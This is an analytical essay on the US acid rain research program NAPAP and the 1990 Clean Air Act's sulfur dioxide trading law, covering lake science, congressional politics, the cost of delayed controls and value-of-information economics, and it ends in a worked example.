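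The best evidence of change over time came from lake sediment. Certain algae live only within a narrow pH range, and their fossils settle in layers that scientists can date, so a core from a lake bed records the lake's past acidity. The utilities' Electric Power Research Institute had started this work before NAPAP joined it. About 40 percent of Adirondack lakes originally had a pH below 6.0, and the cores showed that most of these had become more acidic during the twentieth century. The timing matched the rise of acid rain, not changes in land use.

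In the Adirondacks, 32 percent of brook trout populations and 45 percent of forage fish populations had disappeared within about twenty years, but acid rain could account for only about a third of all the losses. Changes in stocking, the introduction of non-native species and the deliberate removal of existing fish to make room for new ones also contributed.

NAPAP found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops, but it did find damage to some forests, particularly to red spruce at high elevations, and a loss of nutrients from soil. Acid rain also eroded buildings and statues, and the pollution that caused it reduced visibility across much of the East and posed health problems for some people exposed to acidic aerosols, according to the Bangor Daily News. None of these findings came with a widely reported estimate of the damage in dollars.

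NAPAP concluded that lakes would recover fairly quickly if sulfur emissions fell, whereas the 1987 summary had claimed that rapid cuts would do them little good. Schindler thought recovery would be faster still. Canada and Scandinavia had been reducing emissions for at least ten years, and their lakes were improving faster than NAPAP's models predicted. The final draft linked controls to the recovery of hundreds of lakes and streams, and noted that utilities would have to meet the strictest requirements, especially those burning high-sulfur coal in the Midwest.

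Mahoney presented the draft as a middle position. He called acid rain "a long-term problem which should be resolved by permanent measures", and rejected both the view that it was "a flat-out crisis" and the view that it was no problem.

NAPAP released a draft overview of the report, *Assessment highlights*, for public comment, and it revived the old quarrel over summaries. Schindler complained that the overview omitted the strong effects on eastern waters documented in the full report. He wrote that it also made forests, soils and human health sound safe, when the underlying reports had found either a strong correlation with acid rain or too little evidence for a conclusion. Mahoney had at least let critics see the overview before it was final, and he printed scientific objections in the review drafts of the reports, which Kulp had not done.

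### What Title IV required

Title IV set out to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from their 1980 level, mostly at power plants. These cuts came in two phases. Title IV also called for cutting nitrogen oxides by two million tons, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Unfinished Business*.

Phase I began on 1 January 1995. It applied to 261 generating units at 110 of the dirtiest plants, most of them coal-fired and all named in the law. Their limits were based on a rate of 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. Phase II began on 1 January 2000, extended the program to nearly all large fossil-fuel plants and lowered the basic rate to 1.2 pounds. From then on, a national cap limited power plants to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. New plants had to fit under the cap, so growing demand for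 electricity could not undo the cuts.

Utilities could divide the emission cuts among themselves by trading allowances, each of which permitted one ton of sulfur dioxide emissions. EPA gave each unit allowances based on its past fuel use. A large unit that had burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year would receive 50,000 allowances a year in Phase I, at 2.5 pounds per million Btu, and 24,000 in Phase II, at 1.2 pounds. If it had been emitting 80,000 tons a year, its owner had to cut 30,000 tons in Phase I or buy allowances from someone who had cut more than the law required.

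If one utility could remove an extra ton for $200 and another would have to spend $600, the first could remove the ton and sell its spare allowance to the other for $400. Each company would be $200 better off, and total emissions would be the same. Owners could also save allowances for later years. They had to install continuous monitors and owed a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without an allowance.

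Unlike the House bill of 1984, this law did not include a national electricity tax or require scrubbers at the fifty dirtiest plants. It still helped high-sulfur coal somewhat by giving units that installed scrubbers two more years to meet the first deadline.

The two phases resemble the staged control that Nierenberg's panel had recommended in 1983, but Congress set both in advance, so Phase II could start without any further findings.

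The main target also predated nearly all of NAPAP's work, since Mitchell had proposed a cut of that size in 1981. If the research had shaped the decision about how much to cut, the number would probably have changed, or members of Congress would at least have shown some sign of reconsidering it in light of the findings. The target may have stayed the same because no one found a reason in the science to change it, but Congress did not need NAPAP to choose it.

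### How much NAPAP influenced the law

Shortly after the law passed, a congressional staffer told the journal *Science* that the final assessment had been "totally irrelevant" to it. One unnamed staffer's remark is weak evidence, but Milton Russell, who chaired the board that EPA had appointed to review the program, reached nearly the same conclusion. He wrote in *NAPAP* that the program had produced an unprecedented body of research on a major environmental issue, but that its influence on the legislation was "virtually nil".

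Russell gave three reasons: NAPAP had not done enough to assess what its research meant for policy, it had communicated the results too late and too poorly, and there was more political pressure to pass a law than to discuss the issues fully. The program controlled only the first two. The third suggests that a better report might not have mattered much by 1990.

David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that environmental groups had spent "almost no effort" even on monitoring NAPAP's progress because they were trying to get legislation passed. He was speaking on television after his side had won, when he had no reason to emphasize a study that opponents were quoting, but his account fits the dates.

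The Bush administration may have wanted the report to be late. John Knauss, a former head of NOAA, wrote in 1994 that the assessment "did not buttress all parts of the Bush administration's program", and that the administration therefore showed no enthusiasm for publishing it on time. The finished report described acid rain as less than a crisis, so if Knauss is right, delay now suited supporters of controls, whereas under Reagan in the early 1980s it had suited opponents.

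Reason's *Acid Test*, an article sympathetic to the program's dissenters, goes further, claiming that NAPAP had a findings document ready in 1989 and that EPA, under its new administrator William Reilly, refused to approve it until the following July. Knauss's remark partly supports this, but he described a lack of enthusiasm, not a veto. The article is also unreliable about dates. It says the release on 27 July 1990 came "long after" Bush signed the law, but he signed it almost four months later.

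In a 1991 letter to *Science*, Chris Bernabo, NAPAP's first director, blamed the program's management. He argued that NAPAP could have kept pace with Congress if it had released its first assessment in 1985 as planned, and that it then lost its credibility because of "autocratic management". He was defending work done under his own leadership, but his argument would explain why senators had so little from NAPAP in 1989. The 1990 drafts were nearly on time, so their timing doesn't explain it.

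Bernabo thought the program had been of some use. Pielke and Betsill cite his 1993 testimony to Congress for their conclusion that the program influenced policy "only indirectly and unsystematically". They call the word "irrelevant" misleading because NAPAP's information proved useful on a number of policy issues. For this they also cite Ellis Cowling, a scientist at North Carolina State University who had run a smaller acid rain program before NAPAP. Studies that came out through the 1980s could have informed the views of members of Congress long before any assessment did.

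Arthur Johnson's *Confronting Acid Rain* is more generous, presenting NAPAP as a model of cooperation between science and government and the 1990 amendments as its legacy. Both chambers had voted before NAPAP released its findings, so the order of events does not support Johnson's view if he means the final report, though he could be right if he means the whole decade of research.

Schindler doubted that NAPAP had changed even the science much. He found few predictions by reputable scientists of the 1970s that its results had altered, and no breakthroughs in its list of publications. The program spent millions of dollars on a computer model that tracked pollutants hour by hour from their sources to the ground. In his view, the model added little to a National Academy committee's 1983 judgment that local differences in emissions did not matter for controls across a large region. He called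 the program a mediocre return on $570 million.

Schindler's alternative was cheap by comparison. His group acidified a wetland for less than $50,000 in construction costs, using a garbage tractor to power the pumps, and ran the experiment for under $100,000 a year. A few such field studies, begun in 1980 and continued for ten years, could have shown how fast lakes were changing, one of the main points in dispute. NAPAP did no such long-term study in its ten years. Schindler had been a target of the program's defenders, some of whom objected to his criticism through diplomatic channels, and he writes with some relish. But Russell's praise of the research as a "long-term scientific success" does not really rebut his criticism, because a program can produce a great deal of knowledge without making the measurements a decision depends on.

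### The missing comparison of costs and benefits

Congress needed an estimate of what a ten-million-ton cut would save to judge whether it was worth the cost. In *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, Edward Rubin, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for such an estimate when he evaluated two of the five questions in the integrated assessment. He wrote that NAPAP had contributed significantly to the science but had left key gaps in its assessment of the benefits and costs most relevant to policy.

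This resulted from Kulp's decisions years earlier to let the economic research lapse until scientists could measure the effects. By 1990 they could measure some of them, but few economists had worked on the research in the meantime.

NAPAP also left Canada almost entirely out of its assessment. Schindler estimated that acidified lakes numbered in the thousands in the United States and in the hundreds of thousands in Canada, but NAPAP did not analyze how American emissions affected the Canadian lakes. The two governments had been arguing about this damage since 1980. Although a senator might reasonably care less about Canadian lakes than American ones, a comparison that gave the damage in Canada no value would have understated the benefits of controlling emissions.

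According to NAPAP, Title IX of the 1990 law renewed the program and required it to supply the missing analysis by assessing the costs, benefits and effectiveness of Title IV. The first such assessment was NAPAP's *Biennial Report to Congress*, which came out after the controls had taken effect.

### Edward Krug and the claim that Congress ignored the science

Some critics thought NAPAP had shown acid rain to be a minor problem, and that Congress had ignored this finding because it was unwelcome. Their best-known spokesman was Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on NAPAP's research since 1981 and had expected to find serious damage.

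Krug and his colleague Charles Frink published their main argument in *Science* in 1983. Many scientists assumed that acid rain ran off acidic soils into lakes more or less unchanged. Krug and Frink thought the soils and plants were at least as important a source of the lakes' acid as the rain. Loggers in the Adirondacks had cut and burned much of the forest by about 1900, which removed acidic vegetation and made the soil more alkaline. Fish did well for a time. After the state stopped the logging in 1915, the forest grew back, the soil turned acidic again and the fish declined. If the regrowth was the main cause of the decline, cutting emissions might do little for the lakes.

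Krug supported this by comparing places. Florida had the largest number of acidic lakes in the country, although its rain was much less acidic than the Northeast's. Some lakes in Australia and New Zealand had a pH well below 5.0 without any acid rain. The Ohio Valley had the most acidic rain in the country but no acidic lakes.

The first two comparisons show that lakes can be acidic without pollution, which NAPAP accepted. Mahoney said that many of Florida's lakes were naturally acidic. The Ohio Valley is weaker evidence, because the standard theory also predicts healthy lakes wherever the ground neutralizes acid. Sediment cores from the Adirondacks showed that some lakes there had been acidic for centuries, as Krug argued. But most of the naturally more acidic lakes had become even more acidic in the twentieth century, and the timing fitted acid rain, not logging. The recovery of lakes in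 Canada and Scandinavia after emissions fell is also hard to explain if soil and vegetation were the main cause of their acidity.

NAPAP's own conclusions contradict the claim in *Acid Test* that Krug's theory had become the scientific consensus by 1990. *Reason* also reported that the final findings "differed little" from the interim assessment, while Schindler found the two vastly different. They may have been reading different documents, since the draft overview resembled the 1987 summary in tone but the full report did not.

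Krug had a stronger case about the forecasts. *Acid Test* says that in 1981 the National Academy of Sciences had expected the number of acid-dead lakes to more than double by 1990, and this had not happened. Schindler agreed that, with some exceptions, lakes had not continued to decline, but replied that the forecasts had assumed steady or rising emissions, while sulfur emissions had fallen by a quarter in the northeastern United States and by more than half in eastern Canada. That is a fair defense of the scientists, but it also means that anyone still using the old forecasts in 1990 was overstating the danger.

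On 30 December 1990, six weeks after Bush signed the law, Krug and Mahoney appeared on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. The reporter, Steve Kroft, told viewers that environmentalists' claims of catastrophe were overblown and that acid rain contributed to acidity in only about 2 percent of the surface water in the Adirondacks. The 2 percent matches Kulp's figure for lake area below pH 5. NAPAP now thought damage began at pH 6, and Kulp's figure for lakes below that level was much larger.

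EPA responded by attacking Krug. An assistant administrator, William Rosenberg, signed a letter to CBS describing Krug as "on the fringes of environmental science". In a document sent to reporters in January 1991, the agency accused him of "limited scientific credibility" and quoted anonymous reviewers. According to *Acid Test*, EPA had secretly recruited those reviewers from scientists who disagreed with him, to criticize a long assessment that had already passed peer review. Rosenberg apologized to Krug in April. Krug said he had been unable to get research grants since his 1983 article, though the Energy Department had paid for the assessment.

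EPA treated Krug badly, as it conceded in its apology. That treatment doesn't show whether he was right about lakes, and it came too late to affect the votes. But one of his supporters' complaints is justified. *Acid Test* reports that when a congressional committee held a public hearing on the findings, only Moynihan, who had sponsored the program ten years earlier, attended.

Congress paid little attention to NAPAP, but it is unclear whether more attention would have changed the law. "Not a crisis" is compatible with either a strict law or a lenient one, depending on how the value of preventing the remaining damage compares with the cost, and NAPAP had not made that comparison. Richard Lawson, the president of the National Coal Association, and Eileen Claussen, an EPA official, drew different conclusions from the final draft without misquoting it. Lawson used it to argue that the country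 had time to find more cost-effective remedies, and Claussen replied that it clearly linked sulfur emissions to environmental damage.

The policy scholars Herrick and Jamieson, whose 1995 critique Pielke and Betsill quote, saw this as NAPAP's central failure. The program published detailed findings that nonspecialists could hardly use, and advocates could "pick and choose" the facts or uncertainties that suited them. They wrote that NAPAP had failed "to characterize acid rain as a problem, non-problem, or something in between". That is a little unfair to Mahoney, who did choose something in between. But a legislator could not decide from the phrase "a long-term problem" whether to cut three million tons or ten, or whether to start in 1995 or 2005.

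Rayner, a social scientist at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, told Congress in *Global Change Research* (1993) that NAPAP had produced a "technical smorgasbord" for people who had already made up their minds. He doubted that a clearer report would have ended the argument, and said that reducing scientific uncertainty does not settle a conflict while some people still stand to lose a great deal from the decision. Even with a precise count of damaged lakes, Ohio's utilities and miners would still have been paying for cleaner water in New York.

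## Whether the research mandate caused the delay, and what the delay cost

In May 1990, a month after the Senate passed its clean air bill, a coal-company author wrote in a legal handbook for the natural resources industry that acid rain legislation "was delayed pending the completion of a ten year study" (Gardner, 1990, *Acid Rain Controls*). The study was NAPAP, and Gardner presented the delay as background, not as an accusation.

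In the same chapter, Gardner also gave a competing explanation, writing that Reagan had "successfully avoided clean air legislation" and that Bush's election had made a law likely that year. If Congress had really been waiting for the study, we would expect it to have waited a few more months, since the study was still unfinished. To choose between the two explanations, it helps to ask which obstacles to a law in the 1980s would have disappeared without NAPAP.

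### Attempts to force cuts under existing law

States and environmental groups first tried to get emission cuts without a new law. In the early 1980s three eastern states petitioned EPA to find that pollution from other states was stopping them from complying with the Clean Air Act. EPA refused, partly because it considered the data inadequate and partly because it thought Congress had not meant the petitions to serve as a national acid rain program. The courts upheld the refusal for every state except New York, whose case they sent back so EPA could evaluate additional data.

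Here a lack of scientific evidence did help prevent controls. But NAPAP was funding research on how pollution travels between states, so without the program the petitioners would have had even less evidence.

Another part of the Act, somewhat like the ozone trigger, applied if EPA found that American pollution was endangering public health in a foreign country and that the country's law offered the United States similar protection. EPA then had to notify the governors of the polluting states, who had to revise their pollution plans. Carter's EPA administrator made both findings about Canada in letters at the end of his term, months after Congress ordered the ten-year study. This is further evidence that the Carter administration did not see the study as a reason to wait.

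Several eastern states and environmental groups sued to make EPA send the notices, and they won in the district court. An appeals court reversed the decision because the administrator had written letters instead of following the formal rulemaking procedure. A finished NAPAP assessment would not have fixed that procedural error.

### The president and the leaders of Congress

Joskow and Schmalensee write in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998) that Reagan, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Representative John Dingell of Michigan blocked acid rain bills in the 1980s. Schmalensee helped prepare Bush's proposal and negotiate it with the Senate, so this is partly an insider's account.

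Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general, and he could have vetoed any bill that reached him. His cabinet council had objected to the cost of even Ruckelshaus's small plan. NAPAP may still have helped him, because it let him offer a larger research budget in 1984 as an acid rain policy. With no research program to expand, he might have faced more pressure to accept Ruckelshaus's plan. But he could have proposed a new study instead, or the clean-coal program he endorsed two years later.

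Byrd wanted to protect West Virginia's coal industry. The state's power plants emitted more sulfur dioxide per resident than any other state's, and its mines produced high-sulfur coal that other states burned. The figures below, from Joskow and Schmalensee, are for power plants in the mid-1980s.

| State | Tons of sulfur dioxide a year | Pounds per resident |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia (Byrd) | 962,500 | 1,030 |
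| Indiana | 1,519,700 | 551 |
| Ohio | 2,303,100 | 426 |
| New York (Moynihan) | 396,800 | 45 |
| Maine (Mitchell) | 12,200 | 21 |
| Vermont (Stafford) | 200 | 0.6 |

One senator put the conflict more simply, in a remark that Bangor Daily News reprinted: "Bob Byrd's coal is killing George Mitchell's trees."

But Byrd's opposition cannot explain the whole decade of delay, because Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1986 and he set its agenda as majority leader only in 1987 and 1988. The environment committee approved Mitchell's bill in late 1987, within about three months of NAPAP's reassuring interim assessment, but Byrd refused to bring it to the floor. The bill would have cut sulfur dioxide by 12 million tons a year by 2000 and nitrogen oxides by 4 million tons by 1996, according to the League of Conservation Voters.

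After becoming chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981, Dingell blocked all amendments to the Clean Air Act, mainly because any new law would probably have tightened exhaust limits and hurt the Michigan auto industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Clean Air Bill's Demise May Slow Efforts in L.A. Basin* attributes the failure of the 1988 bill to Dingell's opposition to exhaust limits and Byrd's opposition to acid rain controls. Dingell had complained about NAPAP's missed deadlines, but meeting them would not have lowered the cost of cleaner cars for Detroit automakers.

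### Coal jobs and the cost of controls

The high-sulfur coal industry had won a major victory in Congress before NAPAP existed. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments and the rules EPA wrote to carry them out required scrubbers on every new coal plant, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. This removed much of low-sulfur coal's advantage. It also gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running. By 1985, plants that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83 percent of power-plant sulfur dioxide.

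Even members who accepted some controls disagreed about who should pay for them. Philip Sharp of Indiana, who later chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the acid rain title, supported modest cuts but wanted a national electricity tax to pay for them. Western and northeastern states opposed the tax and any new requirement for scrubbers. Who should pay was still the most contentious acid rain issue in January 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Battles Loom as Congress Takes Up Clean Air Bill* (1990).

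If NAPAP made the difference at any point, it was most likely in the 10 to 9 vote against the Waxman-Sikorski bill in May 1984, which a single member could have reversed. The ongoing federal study may have made it easier for the Ohio congressman who cast the deciding vote to oppose the bill, but his state's interests already gave him ample reason to. If he had voted yes, the bill would still have needed approval from Dingell's full committee, which sent no clean air amendments to the House floor between 1981 and 1984, and then from a Republican Senate and Reagan.

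### What changed in 1989

By January 1989 Reagan had left office, and Mitchell had replaced Byrd as majority leader and could decide when the Senate would debate a bill. Bush wanted a law, and officials began drafting one before his inauguration. Dingell still chaired his committee, but he faced a president and a Senate leader who both wanted a bill.

The share of Americans who agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high", whatever the cost, also rose from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent in 1989. There were fewer coal jobs to defend, as the number of miners in eastern mines, including those that produced low-sulfur coal, fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990.

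Allowance trading gave Congress a new way to argue about who should pay. The Environmental Defense Fund circulated a trading plan in 1988 that strongly influenced the administration's proposal. Economists expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, and Congress gave nearly all of them to utilities for free. A senator could therefore win allowances for his state without asking the rest of the country to pay a tax.

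The negotiators also added a rule, known as the ratchet, that scaled down nearly all allocations to fit a fixed total. Extra allowances for one utility therefore came from other utilities and did not increase total emissions. When EPA calculated the Phase II allocations in 1992, the ratchet reduced them by almost 10 percent.

In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*, Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) call the free allowances critical to winning the support, or at least the acquiescence, of midwestern power companies and their representatives. Joskow and Schmalensee's results suggest that the bargain was less generous, because states that produced and burned high-sulfur coal received fewer allowances than they would have under several plausible formulas. Some of these states seem to have sought help for miners and high-sulfur coal instead. The trading plan made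 a deal easier to negotiate, but those states had less power to block one than before.

Byrd nearly upset the deal in March 1990, when he proposed generous financial aid for high-sulfur coal miners who lost their jobs because of the law. Bush had threatened to veto any bill that included it. The amendment, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) called by far the toughest test of the compromise between the Senate and the White House, failed by one vote. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that two Republicans with no such miners in their states voted for it hoping to provoke the veto. The bill might have died over compensation for miners, without anyone needing to invoke scientific uncertainty to oppose it.

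### Passing the law before the final report

Congress voted without the integrated assessment, so its members did not regard the report as a condition for acting. The administration did not need the report to choose a target either. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) states that there were no credible estimates of the benefits of different targets. Officials looked for the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point beyond which each further ton costs much more to remove. They also wanted a cut large enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfill Bush's campaign promise.

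But the votes of 1990 are weaker evidence about 1984. By 1990 NAPAP's ten years were nearly over, so an opponent who asked Congress to wait for its results could delay a vote by only a few months. In 1984 the same request would have meant waiting six years. Joskow and Schmalensee's remark that NAPAP had "no visible effect" on the debates also applies only to 1990. Some members of Congress may have hesitated earlier because of the study, and others may have come to support controls because of its lake survey.

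NAPAP probably did not postpone a ten-million-ton cut, because Reagan and the coal states would have blocked one anyway. The program more plausibly displaced a smaller first step in 1983 or 1984, but the evidence for that is thin.

### Canada's earlier cuts

Canada did not wait for NAPAP. By January 1986 it had launched a major and expensive program to cut its emissions, as the Christian Science Monitor noted in its editorial on the envoys' report. The two governments had largely the same evidence through their joint working groups. According to Schindler, sulfur emissions eventually fell more than twice as far in eastern Canada as in the northeastern United States.

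This shows that a government could justify cuts on the science of the mid-1980s, but the United States might not have made them even if it had never ordered a study, because its politics were different. Canada could expect its own lakes to benefit from cuts at its smelters, while Ohio would have paid mostly to protect lakes elsewhere. The Canadian government also wanted American cuts, and would have had trouble asking for them while its own smelters went on polluting.

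### What six years of delay cost

The cost of the delay is a separate question from its cause. Suppose Congress had passed Title IV in 1984, when OTA compared acting with waiting, and that both phases had begun six years earlier, in 1989 and 1994. Phase I required cuts of about 3.5 million tons a year, and the full target was 10 million. The earlier law would have prevented an extra 3.5 million tons a year from 1989 to 1993, 10 million tons in 1994 and 6.5 million tons a year from 1995 to 1999:

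(3.5 × 5) + 10 + (6.5 × 5) = 60 million tons

The total is the same for any phase-in, because delaying the whole schedule by six years means losing six years of the full cut (6 × 10 = 60).

The estimate is smaller when based on actual emissions. Power plants emitted about 17.5 million tons in 1980 but only 15.9 million in 1990, so part of the reduction came before the law. Cutting emissions from 15.9 million tons to the cap of 8.95 million would remove about 7 million tons a year, or 42 million over six years. Schmalensee and Stavins also report that about a third of the reductions in the program's early years resulted from the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made low-sulfur western coal cheaper in the Midwest. If a third of the 42 million tons would have been eliminated without an acid rain law, the delay added 28 million tons.

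Schmalensee and Stavins put the program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, in 2000 dollars. They compiled these figures from several earlier studies, including a 2005 study by Chestnut and Mills. Dividing the benefits by ten million tons gives $5,900 to $11,600 per ton.

| Assumption about the delay | Extra sulfur dioxide | Benefits lost |
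|---|---|---|
| Six years of the full 10-million-ton cut | 60 million tons | $350 billion to $700 billion |
| Six years of the cut from the 1990 level to the cap | 42 million tons | $250 billion to $490 billion |
| The same, minus a third for cheaper rail transport | 28 million tons | $165 billion to $325 billion |

These figures are rough. The benefit studies may have credited the program with more or less than ten million tons, which would change the value per ton. They also cover a later, larger population, so they probably overstate the benefits of cleaner air in the early 1990s.

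The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (2011) gave a much higher estimate in its report to Congress, with health benefits of $170 billion to $430 billion in 2010 alone and costs of about $3 billion a year. Six years at that rate would total $1 trillion to $2.6 trillion. That would overstate the cost of the delay, because by 2010 power plants were emitting only 5.1 million tons, well below the cap, and utilities had made some of the extra cuts in response to a later federal rule.

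Sulfur dioxide turns into fine sulfate particles that people inhale, and most of the monetary benefit of reducing it, $50 billion to $100 billion a year, comes from preventing early deaths. If the studies valued each death at about $6 million, a common figure in EPA analyses of the period, that is roughly 8,000 to 17,000 deaths a year. Six years of delay would then have caused 50,000 to 100,000 early deaths if it added 60 million tons of emissions, and about half as many if it added 28 million. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute more than 95 percent of the benefits to health, although the categories in their table imply a little over 90 percent.

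Participants in the 1980s debate barely counted these deaths. Janetos recalls that NAPAP's health research dealt mainly with metals that acid water might leach from municipal pipes, a danger that turned out to be largely hypothetical. The evidence on fine particles grew rapidly in the decade after the law passed. NAPAP's final report did mention health problems from acidic aerosols, so the health benefits were not "completely unanticipated", as Schmalensee and Stavins call them, but nobody in Congress was weighing tens of billions of dollars a year in avoided deaths.

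The delay looks much less costly if only the effects on lakes and forests are counted. Schmalensee and Stavins value the ecological benefits at about $0.5 billion a year, so six years of delay would have forgone $3 billion in benefits and saved $3 billion to $12 billion in compliance costs. A 2006 study they cite suggests that the ecological benefits alone were worth more than the program cost. Still, someone in 1984 could reasonably have doubted that cleaner lakes justified the expense, and the large cost of the delay is clear mainly in hindsight.

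NAPAP caused only part of that cost, if any. If there was a 5 percent chance that Congress would have passed the same law six years earlier without the program, the expected loss would be 5 percent of $165 billion to $700 billion, or about $8 billion to $35 billion. That is more than ten times what NAPAP spent. An equal chance that the research brought the law forward by six years would cancel the loss. Nobody has good evidence for either probability, but even a small one matters because the sums are so large.

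### What the country gained by waiting

Waiting made the controls cheaper because the cost of shipping low-sulfur coal by rail from Wyoming and Montana to midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Just over half the units in Phase I complied mainly by switching to low-sulfur coal or blending it with their usual coal, and they made 59 percent of the cuts. Only about 10 percent of units installed scrubbers.

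Trading reduced the cost further. Chan and colleagues cite studies that estimate savings of 15 to 90 percent, depending on which traditional regulation they use for comparison. In 1990, EPA expected the program to cost $6.1 billion a year even with trading. By 1998, the Electric Power Research Institute expected $1.7 billion, and the think tank Resources for the Future expected $1.1 billion.

A law passed in 1984 might have been much less flexible. The Waxman-Sikorski bill would have required scrubbers regardless of the price of western coal. OTA estimated that a large cut in emissions would cost $3 billion to $6 billion a year, or roughly $5 billion to $10 billion in 2000 dollars. That is $3 billion to $9.5 billion a year more than Title IV cost. If an early law had kept costs that high for twenty years, it would have added $60 billion to $190 billion, which is about as much as the lowest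 estimates of the delay's cost and far less than the highest.

The comparison favors waiting because it assumes that Congress would never have amended the law and that few plants could have switched to cheaper coal. Rail rates were already falling in the 1980s, so utilities preparing for a deadline in the early 1990s would have gotten much of the saving if the law had let them choose how to comply.

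The 1990 law also improved monitoring. Its continuous monitors measured each unit's emissions, and nearly every utility complied. One participant in a 2011 workshop told Chan and colleagues that he had at first opposed the monitors because of their cost but later saw them as central to the program's legitimacy.

The extra years helped, but NAPAP deserves little credit for these gains. Congress had deregulated the railroads for other reasons, the trading plan came from economists and an environmental group, and the monitors were installed to make trading work.

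### How lakes and soils have recovered

Title IV reduced emissions faster than Congress required. Power plants emitted 10.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 2004, 36 percent less than in 1990, although they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. They reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007. Less acid fell as a result. NAPAP reported in 2005 that sulfate in rain and snow had dropped by 40 percent in the Northeast since about 1990, and by 25 to 35 percent in the Southeast, the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest.

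The lakes have responded more slowly. The 2005 report found that acid-neutralizing capacity was only beginning to rise in some northeastern waters, including Adirondack lakes. NAPAP and Schindler had expected a quicker recovery. By 2011 NAPAP thought many sensitive forests, lakes and streams were unlikely to recover without more emission cuts, and that Title IV was not enough even to prevent further acidification in these sensitive areas.

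Nitrogen is part of the reason. The law did relatively little to control it, and vehicles and other sources outside the power industry produced more than half of the country's nitrogen oxides. In 2005 NAPAP found no regional decline in nitrate from rain and snow. Janetos writes that scientists had already identified nitrogen as an important threat to forests when the law passed, but policymakers left it for later.

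Title IV also gave EPA no power to tighten the sulfur cap in response to new evidence, whether about slow recovery or about deaths from fine particles. In 2005 EPA tried to lower the cap through a separate rule, but a federal court ruled in 2008 that the agency had exceeded its authority.

Because ecosystems recover slowly, the years of pollution before the law did more damage than the annual figure for ecosystems suggests. Where acid has used up the buffer in the soil, six more years of pollution can mean much more than six more years of damage. That loss is hard to estimate, partly because the government reduced its monitoring after 1990. According to Janetos, agencies moved money from several forest research networks to newer interests in the early 1990s, and nobody carried out the follow-up lake surveys that could have best measured change.

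## When waiting for research is the better choice

Legislators in 1984 did not know how many lakes were at risk or how many people fine particles were killing, and waiting for research can be right under such uncertainty. Economists have worked out that whether to wait depends on what the research could change and on which mistakes a government can undo.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning a fact instead of before. Suppose a government must choose an action a, and the net benefit V also depends on an unknown θ, such as how much damage acid rain does. Then

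value of information = E[max_a V(a, θ)] − max_a E[V(a, θ)]

The first term is the average result when the government learns θ and picks the best action for each value. The second is the best average result it can get by picking one action for all values of θ. The difference is never negative, because a government that learns θ can always ignore it.

The value of new information can be zero, however. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) use a version of this formula to study pollution control and identify two cases in which new information has no economic value: it doesn't change anyone's estimates, or it arrives too late for the policymaker to act on it. Information also has no value for a decision if the same action is best whatever the research finds. If a cut of three million tons makes sense whether 1,000 lakes are acidic or 5,000,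 a better count is no reason to postpone it, though the count might matter a great deal to someone considering a cut of ten million.

### Damage and spending that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed whether to develop wild land. A government can still build on the land later if it waits, but it cannot restore the land after building. If it ignores the chance of learning more about the land's value, it will be too quick to build. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

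With pollution, failing to act may be the step that cannot be undone. An authority that controls pollution and then learns that the lake was never in danger can let the polluter resume, but if it waits and the lake is ruined, the same research comes too late. Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with lakes polluted by nutrients, where trout decline as pollution rises but may not return when it falls, because another species has taken their place.

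They call a period "critical" if an authority that does not act during it expects that control will never be worthwhile afterwards, whatever it learns. In a critical period, the prospect of better research strengthens the case for acting now, because only an authority that has already acted will be able to use the findings. The test is economic, so losing the trout does not make a period critical if the authority would have other good reasons to control pollution later.

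The result is weaker when permanent damage starts only after a lag, because the authority can learn something by waiting and still act in time. Fisher and Hanemann show that the prospect of research may then favor either acting now or waiting. They suspect that information is usually worth more to an authority that has already acted, but they leave that question to case studies. Acid rain probably fit this case better than one with a single critical period, because lakes and soils differed in how much acid they could still neutralize.

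Spending that can't be recovered is a reason to wait for more research. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this argument for business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a plant gives up the chance to learn more first, so it should require a larger expected profit than it would if it could get its money back.

In the early 1980s, Baltimore Gas and Electric was planning a coal plant expected to cost $1 billion and did not know whether regulators would require scrubbers (EPRI Journal, 1983). It could include scrubbers in the design, or pay for a more complex design that would let it add them later or do without. It could also buy power for four years in the hope that cleaner technology would be ready. In the analysis, the best option was a conventional plant with scrubbers, opening in 1994. But if one process for turning coal into gas became likely enough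 to be ready in time, it was better to delay the decision until 1988. Christopher Poindexter, a vice president of the company, cautioned that waiting for all the information means not making the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose that controlling a pollutant costs 3 a year. There is a 40 percent chance that control prevents damage of 8 a year, and a 60 percent chance that it prevents damage of only 1. A free ten-year study will show which is true. The government plans for thirty years and gives later years the same weight as early ones.

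Controlling emissions gains 5 a year if the damage is high and loses 2 a year if it is low. With a 40% chance that the damage is high, the expected gain is 0.8 a year (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2). A government that knows whether the damage is high controls emissions only when it is, so its expected gain is 2 a year (0.4 × 5).

| Policy | Years 1–10 | Years 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent control now | 8 | 16 | 24 |
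| Study first, then control only if damage is high | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Control now, study alongside, stop if damage is low | 8 | 40 | 48 |

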